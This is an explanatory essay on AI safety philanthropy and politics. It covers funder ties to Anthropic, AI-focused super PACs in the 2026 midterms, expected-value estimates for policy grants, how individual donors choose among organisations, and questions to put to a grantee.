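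The memo also describes an "Anthropic knot" of personal ties, most of which are real. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, once shared a home with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He now works at Anthropic and, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Both Amodeis say they don't belong to the effective altruism movement, which is hard to believe entirely. But these ties don't show that non-profits take instructions from Anthropic. Several non-profits publicly attacked its draft bill three weeks after Curi and Caputo's report.

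### Did secrecy cost the groups trust?

People inside the AI safety community make the more serious complaint that some of their colleagues gave officials one reason for a policy while privately holding another. Habryka, Segerie and Green-Lowe have all argued something like this. Suppose a researcher persuades a senator's aide to support chip controls by talking about Chinese weapons. If the aide later reads that the researcher and the researcher's funder mainly fear extinction, the aide will probably wonder what else the researcher left out, even if every claim about China was true.

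Concealment might look sensible for a while, as an example with invented numbers shows. A group has good relations with 100 congressional offices. If it were open about extinction, it would lose 20 of them immediately. If it stays quiet, it loses none at first, but each year it runs a 10% risk that a journalist exposes it and 60 offices drop it. After three years of silence it can expect to have about 84 offices left, more than the 80 it would have kept by being open. After four years it can expect 79, and the figure keeps falling. Concealment therefore suits a short campaign better than a field that plans to be in Washington for decades.

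This calculation also leaves out the harm to other groups. Many groups share a funder, so an aide who feels misled by one may stop trusting the rest, including those that were open from the start. Each group therefore has less reason to be candid than is good for the field.

Another critic from inside the community disliked that people sought government jobs with no policy in mind and trusted someone else in the network to eventually work out what to do. The critic was more comfortable with people who admitted to themselves that they were gaining influence first and would look for a use for it later. Without that admission, a young official may simply defer to whichever thinkers the network admires, who in the past included Bankman-Fried.

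Defenders of discretion can fairly say that much of this influence was never hidden. Open Philanthropy publishes a list of its grants, which made it much easier for reporters to trace the money. People who join the government from unions or oil companies don't usually begin meetings by explaining their deepest motives. Private conversations also let officials ask basic questions without embarrassment. And many people have two honest reasons for wanting a policy, and they may reasonably start with the one the listener shares.

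That defence covers someone who doesn't volunteer a motive but would answer truthfully if an official asked, not someone who would lie and claim to care only about competition with China. There seems to be no well-documented case of a fellow or researcher lying in this way, although in Segerie's account of the joint UN submission, groups agreed to leave out the risks that worried them.

There is also little evidence that exposure reduced trust in the groups. Two years after Politico's first story, Horizon still had a record of placements with both parties. Some offices may have become more cautious in ways outsiders couldn't observe.

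Openness would probably not have prevented this year's attacks. The Defense Department posted its slogan within days of Amodei publishing an essay under his own name asking for slower AI development. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the campaign as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. People with that aim will attack open advocates as readily as secretive ones, though they have more material when the advocates have hidden something.

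The effective altruism movement has decided to explain itself more. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that people are now curious about it. He also said that for many years global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI has. That may soon change, because Coefficient Giving's AI grants are growing so fast.

### Two networks of super PACs

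Spending on elections was much larger and more public. An early attempt failed in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent more than $10 million to help Carrick Flynn, who had worked at GovAI and CSET, in an Oregon congressional primary. Flynn lost by about two to one.

Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Carson has also been president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First's central body, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors. It passes money to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans, and one for both.

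Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early this year on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. By April the group had sent $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that, given Anthropic's condition, this money must have come from other donors, whom the group declined to name. The super PACs' few named donors included two Anthropic researchers.

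Anthropic's condition matters less than it seems, because Public First can use Anthropic's money for staff and general advertising and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic also gave more later. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the group's total funding at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Public First says it spent over $63 million on the midterms. If all of Anthropic's $40 million had stayed out of elections, the other donors' $40 million could not have covered that. Either the group raised more afterwards, or the $63 million includes general advertising, or some of Anthropic's later money came without the condition.

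The industry's own network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and raised $125 million, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wants a single federal framework instead of state laws. Transformer noted that, unlike Public First Action, it names the donors to its super PACs. It may have been less open about its spending. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center complained to the election regulator that two of the network's super PACs had each sent more than 90% of their spending to companies whose official addresses were mail centres.

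Voters often couldn't tell that the advertisements had anything to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her, and that one for an Oregon Democrat mentioned drug companies and local jobs. Generic advertisements may well be the best way to help a candidate, but they are awkward for a network that lists transparency as its main demand of AI companies.

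### What the money changed in the midterms

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, these win rates show little about either network's influence, and the individual races are more informative.

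| Candidate | Spending by the AI networks and their allies | Result | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York House primary | $15 million for him, $8 million against | Lost | It was a crowded race in which he began well behind |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina House primary | Over $1.6 million for her | Won narrowly | She already held the seat |
| Scott Wiener, California House seat | $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won | He was a well-known state senator |
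| Manny Rutinel, Colorado House seat | Support from Public First | Won | The national swing to Democrats |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate seat | $4.8 million for her | Lost | The same swing |
| Byron Donalds, governor of Florida | Over $2 million for him | Won | Florida usually elects Republicans |

Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, and industry groups presented his defeat as a warning to other legislators. But he lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. The early attacks may have helped him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that he was far from the lead until the industry made him its first target. One advertisement falsely claimed that groups funded by Bankman-Fried were backing him, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play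 to influence the 2026 elections*. Bankman-Fried had once funded effective altruist groups, and some people in the movement had donated to Bores.

Neither network did much to cause the Democratic victory in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both had largely withdrawn by then. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), an Intercept analysis published a few days before the vote found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and no plausible amount of advertising about AI could explain a swing that large.

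Voters' own views on AI mattered more than the networks' money, though it's unclear how much. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing. Much of the anger was about data centres and electricity bills rather than extinction, so safety groups can't treat the result as a mandate for their proposals.

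Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigning had some effect in primaries, unlike in general elections. Foushee's narrow win in March is therefore the most likely case of Public First deciding a seat. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her win could matter. But her opponent came from the party's left, which has often asked for stricter rules on AI companies than Foushee has, so it isn't obvious that the $1.6 million bought a more helpful vote.

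The industry's spending did not reliably win agreement either. Donalds endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future spent $2 million on him. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The campaign against Bores also angered people at OpenAI so much that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

Leading the Future may still benefit from allies in Congress, since it only needs to block or weaken bills. Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote strict state laws, could be more valuable to supporters of those bills than several members who only vote for them. Public First can claim only part of the credit for either of them.

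### Can groups oppose the companies that made their donors rich?

The new donors described in the first section will often owe their wealth to Anthropic. Some older donors also have ties to the company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor who says he has since moved his shares into a non-profit vehicle. Karnofsky helped run the field's largest funder while married to Anthropic's president, though he disclosed this publicly.

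These ties haven't stopped open disagreement. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, called in 2023 for a pause that would have covered Anthropic. Encode and LawAI criticised Anthropic's draft bill in October, and the company changed its position. Wiblin, whose employer has long relied on Open Philanthropy's grants, wants Congress to make Anthropic's staff explain under oath why they think it is safe to let AI systems improve themselves.

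A watchdog's complaints against its donor's competitors are weaker evidence that it is independent. A donor who owns Anthropic shares loses nothing, and might gain, when the watchdog accuses OpenAI or SpaceXAI of breaking California's law.

Company money has limited what at least one non-profit disclosed. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath, and got access to most of the problems. Epoch didn't reveal the arrangement until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model's high score on the test. Epoch later said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying. This was a contract with a company rather than a gift from a shareholder, but a donor can attach similar conditions.

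Public First is the hardest case because half of its known money came from Anthropic. This year the company and the network mostly wanted the same things, including a role for state laws, so the election didn't test the network's independence. A better test would be whether the network spends against a candidate who supports a bill that Anthropic likes and most safety groups oppose.

Share prices probably create less pressure than personal loyalty does. Suppose a group gets $500,000 a year from people who hold Anthropic stock, and it campaigns for a law that would cut the stock's value by 10%. If gifts fell in proportion, the group would lose $50,000, which most groups could survive. But if the donors felt it had betrayed their friends and colleagues, it would lose the whole $500,000. The group's director might avoid the campaign without being asked to, and no public record would show it.

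### Has the backlash cost the groups any policy?

The most likely loss came in May. White House staff had spent months preparing an executive order that would subject new AI models to an extended government review. In a last-minute call, Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March but still had influence with the president, persuaded Trump to drop it, Hindustan Times reported. Trump signed a scaled-back version in June. Later, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator.

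In both cases, though, opponents of regulation won through direct access to the president. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Trump changed his mind because he learned who funds safety groups. He also ended up with more oversight than he wanted a year earlier. June's order and a national security memorandum issued the same week came seven months after Sacks's attack on the "doomers", and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets them as a more cautious approach.

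The attacks don't seem to have persuaded the public. Forlini reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the administration's campaign began, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Illinois passed its law in the summer, and Trahan made her federal bill stricter in November. The backlash has hurt Anthropic more than it has hurt the non-profits, since White House officials advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump months before the memo appeared.

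The main danger is that Republicans will come to accept the label. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, about 70% leaned left, which makes it easy to present AI safety as a Democratic cause with rich backers. Supporters of a strict law can't override a veto without Republican senators, and a senator facing a primary might not want to appear beside a group that the president's allies call a cult. So far, though, prominent conservatives have independently asked for similar rules. In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

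## How can a donor weigh the gains against the harms?

To compare a grant's possible gains and harms, donors usually estimate its expected value. For each policy the grant might affect, they multiply the change in the policy's chance of being adopted by the policy's effect on existential risk. They then add up the results, counting harms as negative.

Suppose a grant makes a useful law 1 percentage point more likely, and the law would lower the risk by half a point. The grant also makes a bad law half a point more likely, and that law would raise the risk by 0.4 points. The expected reduction in risk is (0.01 × 0.5) − (0.005 × 0.4) = 0.003 percentage points. Such small changes are often given in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so the expected reduction is 0.3 basis points.

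Nobody knows any of these four inputs for a real grant, but a few people have tried to estimate how much strong policy would help.

### How much safer would strong policy make the world?

One source for this input is Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover. He puts it at about 45% in roughly today's world, which he calls "Plan D", and about 19% under a strong international slowdown, or "Plan A". On these estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 26 percentage points, compared with 38 on his earlier figures.

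Greenblatt has a good record of forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, but nobody has a record of forecasting takeovers.

The 26 points probably also overstate what a successful campaign would achieve. A world where the United States and China agree to slow down is likely to have competent leaders and clear evidence of danger, and both would lower the risk even without an agreement. And few grants aim at anything as large as Plan A. A whistleblower law might be worth passing, but it would move the world only slightly away from Plan D.

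A second estimate comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which formally models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers. In the model, a regulator makes the company move some of the computing power that serves customers to safety research, most of it early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this rule cuts it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, to 14%.

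These reductions, of 24 and 11 points, are surprisingly large for a rule that doesn't restrict capability research. But Gan assumes the starting risk, and also assumes that more computing power produces knowledge that makes later systems safer. People who think current safety research won't work on far more capable systems would reject the second assumption. The model is still useful because it shows how much the reduction depends on the starting risk. The same rule reduces risk by more than twice as much for someone who starts at 75%.

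### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a donor gives $5 million to an advocacy group, and the grant raises the probability of Plan A by 1 in 10,000. On Greenblatt's newer figures, Plan A lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, so the grant lowers it by 0.0001 × 26 = 0.0026 percentage points, or 0.26 of a basis point. At that rate, each basis point of risk reduction costs about $19 million.

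Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the campaign backfires and makes Plan A less likely by the same amount, perhaps by turning one party against the plan. The average benefit drops to 40% of the original (0.7 − 0.3), and a basis point costs $48 million. If a backfire also does twice as much harm as a success does good, only 10% of the benefit remains (0.7 − 0.3 × 2), and the cost rises to $192 million.

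| Chance of backfiring | Size of the harm compared with the gain | Expected change in risk, in basis points | Cost per basis point of reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.26 | $19 million |
| 30% | Equal | −0.10 | $48 million |
| 30% | Twice as large | −0.026 | $192 million |
| 32% | Twice as large | −0.010 | $481 million |
| 35% | Twice as large | +0.013 | The grant raises the risk |

If the possible harm and gain are the same size, a grant does more harm than good in expectation once its chance of backfiring passes 50%. This threshold falls to 33% if the harm is twice as large as the gain, and to 25% if it is three times as large. In general, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + k), where k is the size of the harm divided by the size of the gain.

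The last three rows differ by only five percentage points in the chance of backfiring. No donor can estimate that chance that precisely, and well-informed people disagree by much more about real policies such as export controls.

Even $192 million per basis point can look cheap. If an AI takeover would kill everyone, cutting its chance by one basis point would save about 820,000 lives on average, at about $234 each. The best global health charities need a few thousand dollars to save a life. So for a donor who accepts these inputs, whether a grant helps at all matters far more than whether it is somewhat better or worse than another.

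That conclusion depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000. If the true figure were 1 in a million, the cost in the third row would be over $23,000 per life, and the health charities would be the better choice unless the donor also gave weight to future generations.

### Why such figures mislead

Most people have no intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, since both seem very unlikely. A donor can therefore change the answer a hundredfold by choosing one rather than the other, without noticing that they have made a controversial assumption.

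The errors also tend to go in the same direction. A donor who likes a group will probably overrate its influence, the value of its policy, and its chance of avoiding mistakes. If each of these three estimates is double its true value, their product is eight times the true value.

Spreading money across several groups doesn't protect a donor against being wrong about a policy if the groups all support it. If export controls raise the risk, grants to ten groups that support them all raise it too. A donor who wants that protection has to fund people who disagree about the policy, or work that would help whether or not the policy is a good one.

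Choosing the grant that looks best makes a donor more likely to fund a group they have overrated. Suppose ten groups are equally good, but the donor's estimate of each is independently as likely to be half its true value as twice it. There's a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that the donor overrates at least one group, in which case they will pick an overrated one.

Past successes can also mislead donors, because they show the average effect of earlier spending, while a new grant pays for additional work. Suppose the field has spent $1 billion and raised the chance of Plan A from 5% to 10%. On average, each $5 million raised the chance by 2.5 in 10,000. But if the first $500 million produced four of those five percentage points, a new $5 million grant that is as effective as the second $500 million would raise the chance by only 1 in 10,000.

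The AI Risk Mitigation Fund explains in *Our grantmaking process* that it considers what extra money would do, as well as the value of existing work. It also accepts a high risk of failure, as a venture capital firm does, because one policy proposal that influences governments could make up for many that officials ignore. The comparison works less well for lobbying, because an investor in a failed start-up can lose only the investment, while lobbying can also do harm.

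Events also change the inputs faster than donors can revise them. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that AI's importance to voters had risen as much as in the whole previous year. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, had a meeting with one representative that week, and about six turned up. Some of that interest would have led to bills without more money from donors. But advocates may achieve more when lawmakers are asking them what to do, so it isn't clear whether the summer's accidents made a grant more or less valuable.

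### What published estimates assume

Coefficient Giving has published an estimate of this kind for a policy unrelated to AI. The Jones Act, a century-old law, reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. Dylan Matthews of Coefficient calculated that Coefficient should be willing to pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early, according to a fundraising letter that Zvi (2026) published in December.

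Coefficient's global health and wellbeing teams want at least 1,000 units of benefit for each dollar, so $1.7 million has to buy 1.7 billion units on average. If that money buys a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early, early repeal must be worth 170 billion units (1.7 billion ÷ 0.01). Economists can check that figure by studying the voyages that ships would make without the law, but a donor would still have to guess how much lobbying it takes to produce a 1% chance. For AI policy, donors have to guess both the value of the policy change and the amount of lobbying needed.

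A private donor tried to weigh the gains against the harms in November 2024, when he compared AI policy with technical research. He reasoned that an extra dollar for technical research matters only if total spending turns out to be close to what a solution needs, just as one vote matters only if an election would otherwise be tied. His middle guesses were that making AI safe would take $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion.

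Both guesses are very uncertain, so the situation is less hopeless than it sounds. If each has, for illustration, a standard deviation of a factor of ten, there's about an 8% chance that spending will be enough. His model found policy about three times as cost-effective as technical research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, policy was more than a thousand times as cost-effective, but technical research was the better choice if the problem had a roughly even chance of being solved without government help.

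He admitted that he had decided to fund policy before he built the model, and that he would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that decision. He would have changed his mind only if no reasonable version of the model fitted his beliefs. Many people probably use such models this way, though few say so. The model helps show which beliefs affect the answer, but it is poor evidence that the answer is right.

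Other estimates don't extend to existential risk. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* predict whether particular grantees will achieve particular results. One predicts whether, by the end of 2028, two official documents will cite new work by the research group Forethought as a basis for action. FutureSearch considers the strict citation requirement the main obstacle to this outcome, because official bodies rarely credit outside think tanks. A donor who relied on citations would therefore tend to underrate Forethought's influence, and still wouldn't know whether that influence made anyone safer.

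Manifund, a platform that gives selected people budgets for making grants, has judged its past grants by how much money the recipients later attracted. *Regranting in 2026* says that Manifund's early support for the technical group Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by that standard, because Manifund links it to the very large grant for Resolution. Later funders may well have had good reasons, but a grant scores well by this standard if they gave money, whether or not they were right to.

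### How actual donors have chosen

The donor with the policy model then assessed 28 organisations, spending an hour or two on each. He preferred groups that try to persuade American policymakers, focus on extinction and need money. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 each to PauseAI Global and a small project that tests which messages about AI risk persuade people. The Center for AI Policy came third on his list. With a lot more money, he might have funded GovAI, IAPS and METR. He would not have funded CSET, Horizon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or The Future Society, and he thought it slightly more likely than not that the world would be better off without Horizon.

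One commenter said the ranking was negatively correlated with their own beliefs, which they had mostly taken from people they trusted. The commenter and the ranker both want to prevent extinction but disagree strongly, and much of the disagreement comes from what they count as evidence.

The donor mainly read what each group had published. He found many reports vague, such as one that advised a government to make regulation more coherent and less inefficient, and he reasoned that a group with poor public work probably does poor private work too. This approach misses a lot. He called The Future Society's recent publications almost entirely irrelevant to existential risk, but the group had spent years pressing for European rules on general-purpose models. He saw no benefit from CSET's influence, though its former staff had helped bring about the chip controls. But a donor who thinks those controls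 are harmful would have another reason to avoid CSET.

Coefficient Giving relies much more on private knowledge. Its grantmakers can spend months learning about one area and hear things that groups won't publish. After two and a half years of making AI governance grants there, Hazell (2026) says in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and jokes that readers will have to trust him.

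His best public example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, a programme for training AI safety researchers. Its first round had five fellows, and each round now has about 100. That is a good record, but MATS mostly trains technical researchers, so an outsider can't tell from it whether Coefficient's governance grants have done as well.

The private donor distrusted this approach so much that he generally avoided any group that Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, had funded. He thought it favoured respectable organisations that played down extinction. His rule also had a practical advantage, since a group the largest funder won't support is more likely to need a small donor's money.

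Zvi tells readers not to let him or anyone else decide what matters to them. Donors shouldn't fund a group that supports a policy they consider bad, however highly others rate the group. In 2025 Zvi gave little weight to training programmes, partly because he expected other people to fund them, and favoured groups that influence company or government policy directly. Coefficient, by contrast, puts a lot of money into training.

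He leaves groups he considers poor choices off his list without saying so. A missing group may therefore be one he rejected or one he never looked at. He also had no time to update the list in 2026.

In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, another individual grantmaker thinks that superintelligence with the wrong goals would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe and that current methods would produce it by default. They therefore fund only work that might delay or prevent it, such as technical research ambitious enough to apply to systems far beyond today's. On that view, a law that makes companies publish safety plans is worth very little unless it leads to something much stronger.

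These donors also disagree about whether AI companies' goodwill matters. A commenter on the private donor's list argued that the outcome might depend on whether a company's executives give 10% or 20% of their AI systems' time to safety research at a critical moment. The commenter thought even five strict bills might not be worth it if they made those executives see safety researchers as political enemies. The donor replied that this argument relied on several strong assumptions. But he also said he didn't expect protests for a pause to work and was only choosing the least bad plan.

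His list was soon out of date. The Center for AI Policy laid off most of its staff seven months later. PauseAI's global and American organisations recently split acrimoniously, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, whose author sides with the global one. But the donor kept his main argument, concluding again in 2025 that advocacy was far more neglected than research and that the few advocacy groups got little support from grantmakers.

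### Too much money for too few groups

The money expected from AI company shares could change which gifts are useful. Leicht warns that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington have experienced political staff and contacts in Congress, so new donors will find few alternatives to them. Groups funded first can build a track record and connections that help them raise more.

He sees two bad outcomes. Donors could give these few groups more than they can use well, which would tie the whole field to one strategy and invite a backlash, or donors who dislike the strategy could give nothing. He points out that heavy spending by industry has already made some candidates avoid talking about AI. He would rather donors built a wider range of groups, including some that would accept limits on state laws in return for strong federal rules.

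Splitting money between groups helps here because the tenth million dollars given to one lobbying group will probably achieve less than the first, and because one dominant network is an easy target. Without such reasons, splitting money between equally good options wouldn't raise its expected value. Other people in the field want it to unite behind a single demand, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons did. The two approaches are partly compatible because groups with different allies can ask for the same thing, but donors should expect some of Leicht's new groups to lobby against the existing ones.

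There may also be too few ideas to fund. In April 2026 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company at $180 billion. He wrote in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that nobody seemed to have a concrete plan for using that much wealth to make AI go well, and offered prize money for suggestions.

The money might not arrive, or might not last. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that longstanding donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI, so they might not be able to replace the lost gifts.

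According to another comment in his essay, a crash might not matter, because funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That's partly right, but share prices could also collapse while the technology kept improving, because a government took over a leading company or cheaper competitors destroyed its profits. An estimated 10% chance of an 80% loss gives an average loss of only 8%, but a group that has doubled its staff in expectation of new gifts would lose far more. Nan Ransohoff's projection of new giving could also rise or fall sharply if its assumptions changed. Stan notes that the yearly total could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

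### Is there room for another gift?

An organisation has room for more funding if it could use extra money well and wouldn't get that money anyway. Suppose a donor gives $50,000 to an institute and Coefficient Giving then reduces its own grant by $50,000. The institute gains nothing, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient Giving funds with the money it saved.

Astral Codex Ten argues that big donors already cover most of the obvious opportunities, but that partisan groups and candidates need small donors because they can't accept some kinds of institutional money. Hazell is less confident that the big funders cover everything. He saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that seemed good enough because it had too few staff to examine them. He estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. If they direct $1 billion this year, each is responsible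 for about $17 million to $33 million on average.

Busy grantmakers prefer large grants because a small one takes almost as long to check. Longview rarely considers anything below $200,000, according to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) announced a funding round on what countries other than the United States and China can do, with most grants expected to be between $100,000 and $2 million. An individual donor might therefore find and fund a good $30,000 project more easily than a foundation could.

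Local knowledge also helps most here. Zvi argues that big funders have probably already supported the groups that look excellent to everyone, so those still asking for money include many that others have examined and declined. A donor who knows why others haven't funded a project can judge it much better. It could be a bargain if other funders have never heard of it, but probably isn't if they know the founder and consider them unreliable. The Center for AI Policy looked like a neglected bargain to people who judged it by its meetings and bills, but people who had worked there knew about its management problems.

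But donors shouldn't give only to groups that are about to run out of money. Zvi warns that if everyone did, organisations would gain by putting their best work in danger, and those that saved carefully would lose out.

Some donors are now trying to solve this problem together. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) describes a platform launched by Oliver Habryka. Each donor or adviser draws a curve for each applicant showing how much they value the first dollar, the next, and so on. They then take turns giving to whatever they value most at that point, so that they don't all wait for someone else to pay. About $20 million was due to go through the first round. Anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year can take part as a funder, and fees are up to 5%. A donor who follows the platform's advisers should find out what they think of governance groups, since Habryka believes that many of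 the field's successes did harm.

### Would technical research be a better choice?

Technical research and governance each depend on the other. Suppose the safeguards that researchers have developed would cut existential risk by 20 points if companies used all of them, but companies use only half, so the risk falls by 10. A law that raises their use to 60% gains 2 points. Research that makes the safeguards a fifth better also gains 2 points. If companies already used 90% of the safeguards, the same research would gain 3.6 points. (These numbers are invented too.)

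The choice therefore depends on whether a donor thinks AI safety mainly lacks technical ideas or companies willing to use them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, used to think that preventing AI from pursuing its own goals would take brilliant new insights. He now sees a list of about 40 fairly easy measures that would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become much more doubtful that companies will have the time and willingness to implement them. A donor who agrees with him should favour governance, while one who expects those measures to fail on far more capable systems should prefer ambitious research, or campaigns to delay such systems until the research succeeds.

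Technical research has some advantages over governance work for a cautious donor. Other researchers can check within months whether a method works, while a law might take ten years to pass and never get a clear test. Donors can also fund technical research from accounts that tax law bars from supporting election campaigns. This research can backfire too, because methods that make a model follow instructions also make the model easier to sell, but it is less likely to turn a political party against all efforts to reduce AI risk.

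A small donor probably adds less by funding technical work, though. Coefficient Giving already favours it, and through Project Tailwind now offers founders up to $20 million to build an organisation. Favaloro, who made technical grants there, wrote before the programme's recent growth that a staff shortage had limited it and that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. A donor without technical training is unlikely to find the ones they missed. Lobbying groups have fewer large funders, and a donor who understands politics can judge the groups without technical training.

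### What to ask an organisation

Balsa Research, which wrote the letter about the Jones Act, is a good example of how a policy group can answer a donor. It says that $250,000 would let it carry on much as it is and hire an editor, and that $650,000 is the most it could realistically use in a year. It lists the cost of each new post. It also admits that it gave about $60,000 to two teams of academics who haven't produced meaningful results, and that it should have hired someone in Washington sooner.

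An AI governance organisation should be able to answer at least these questions.

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which decision are you trying to change, and who makes it? | A named office or committee, and a date by which it has to decide |
| How would that decision make extinction or loss of control less likely? | Each step, including the one the group finds least convincing |
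| What will happen if you do nothing? | Other groups working on the same thing, and what they can't do |
| How could you succeed and still make things worse? | A specific danger, and something the group has changed because of it |
| What would you do with this gift that you can't do now? | A budget with the gift and one without it |
| Which funders have turned you down, and why? | Reasons that the donor can check with someone else |
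| Who pays you, and when did you last oppose their interests? | Names, conditions on the money, and an example |
| How long could you keep your staff if AI shares fell by 80%? | A number of months |
| What would persuade you to stop this project? | A result that could realistically happen within a year |

The fourth answer deserves the most weight, because the result of the worked example depended on the chance of backfiring. A group that can't think of a way its success could do harm probably hasn't talked to the people who disagree with it. The donor should also ask one of those people.

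A group can reasonably refuse to name officials who would be embarrassed, but it can usually offer the donor a private conversation with someone who was there. For a gift of a few hundred dollars, this would take up more of the group's time than the money is worth. Zvi suggests matching the effort to the size of the gift. A small donor could ask just two or three of these questions, or give through someone who has already asked them.
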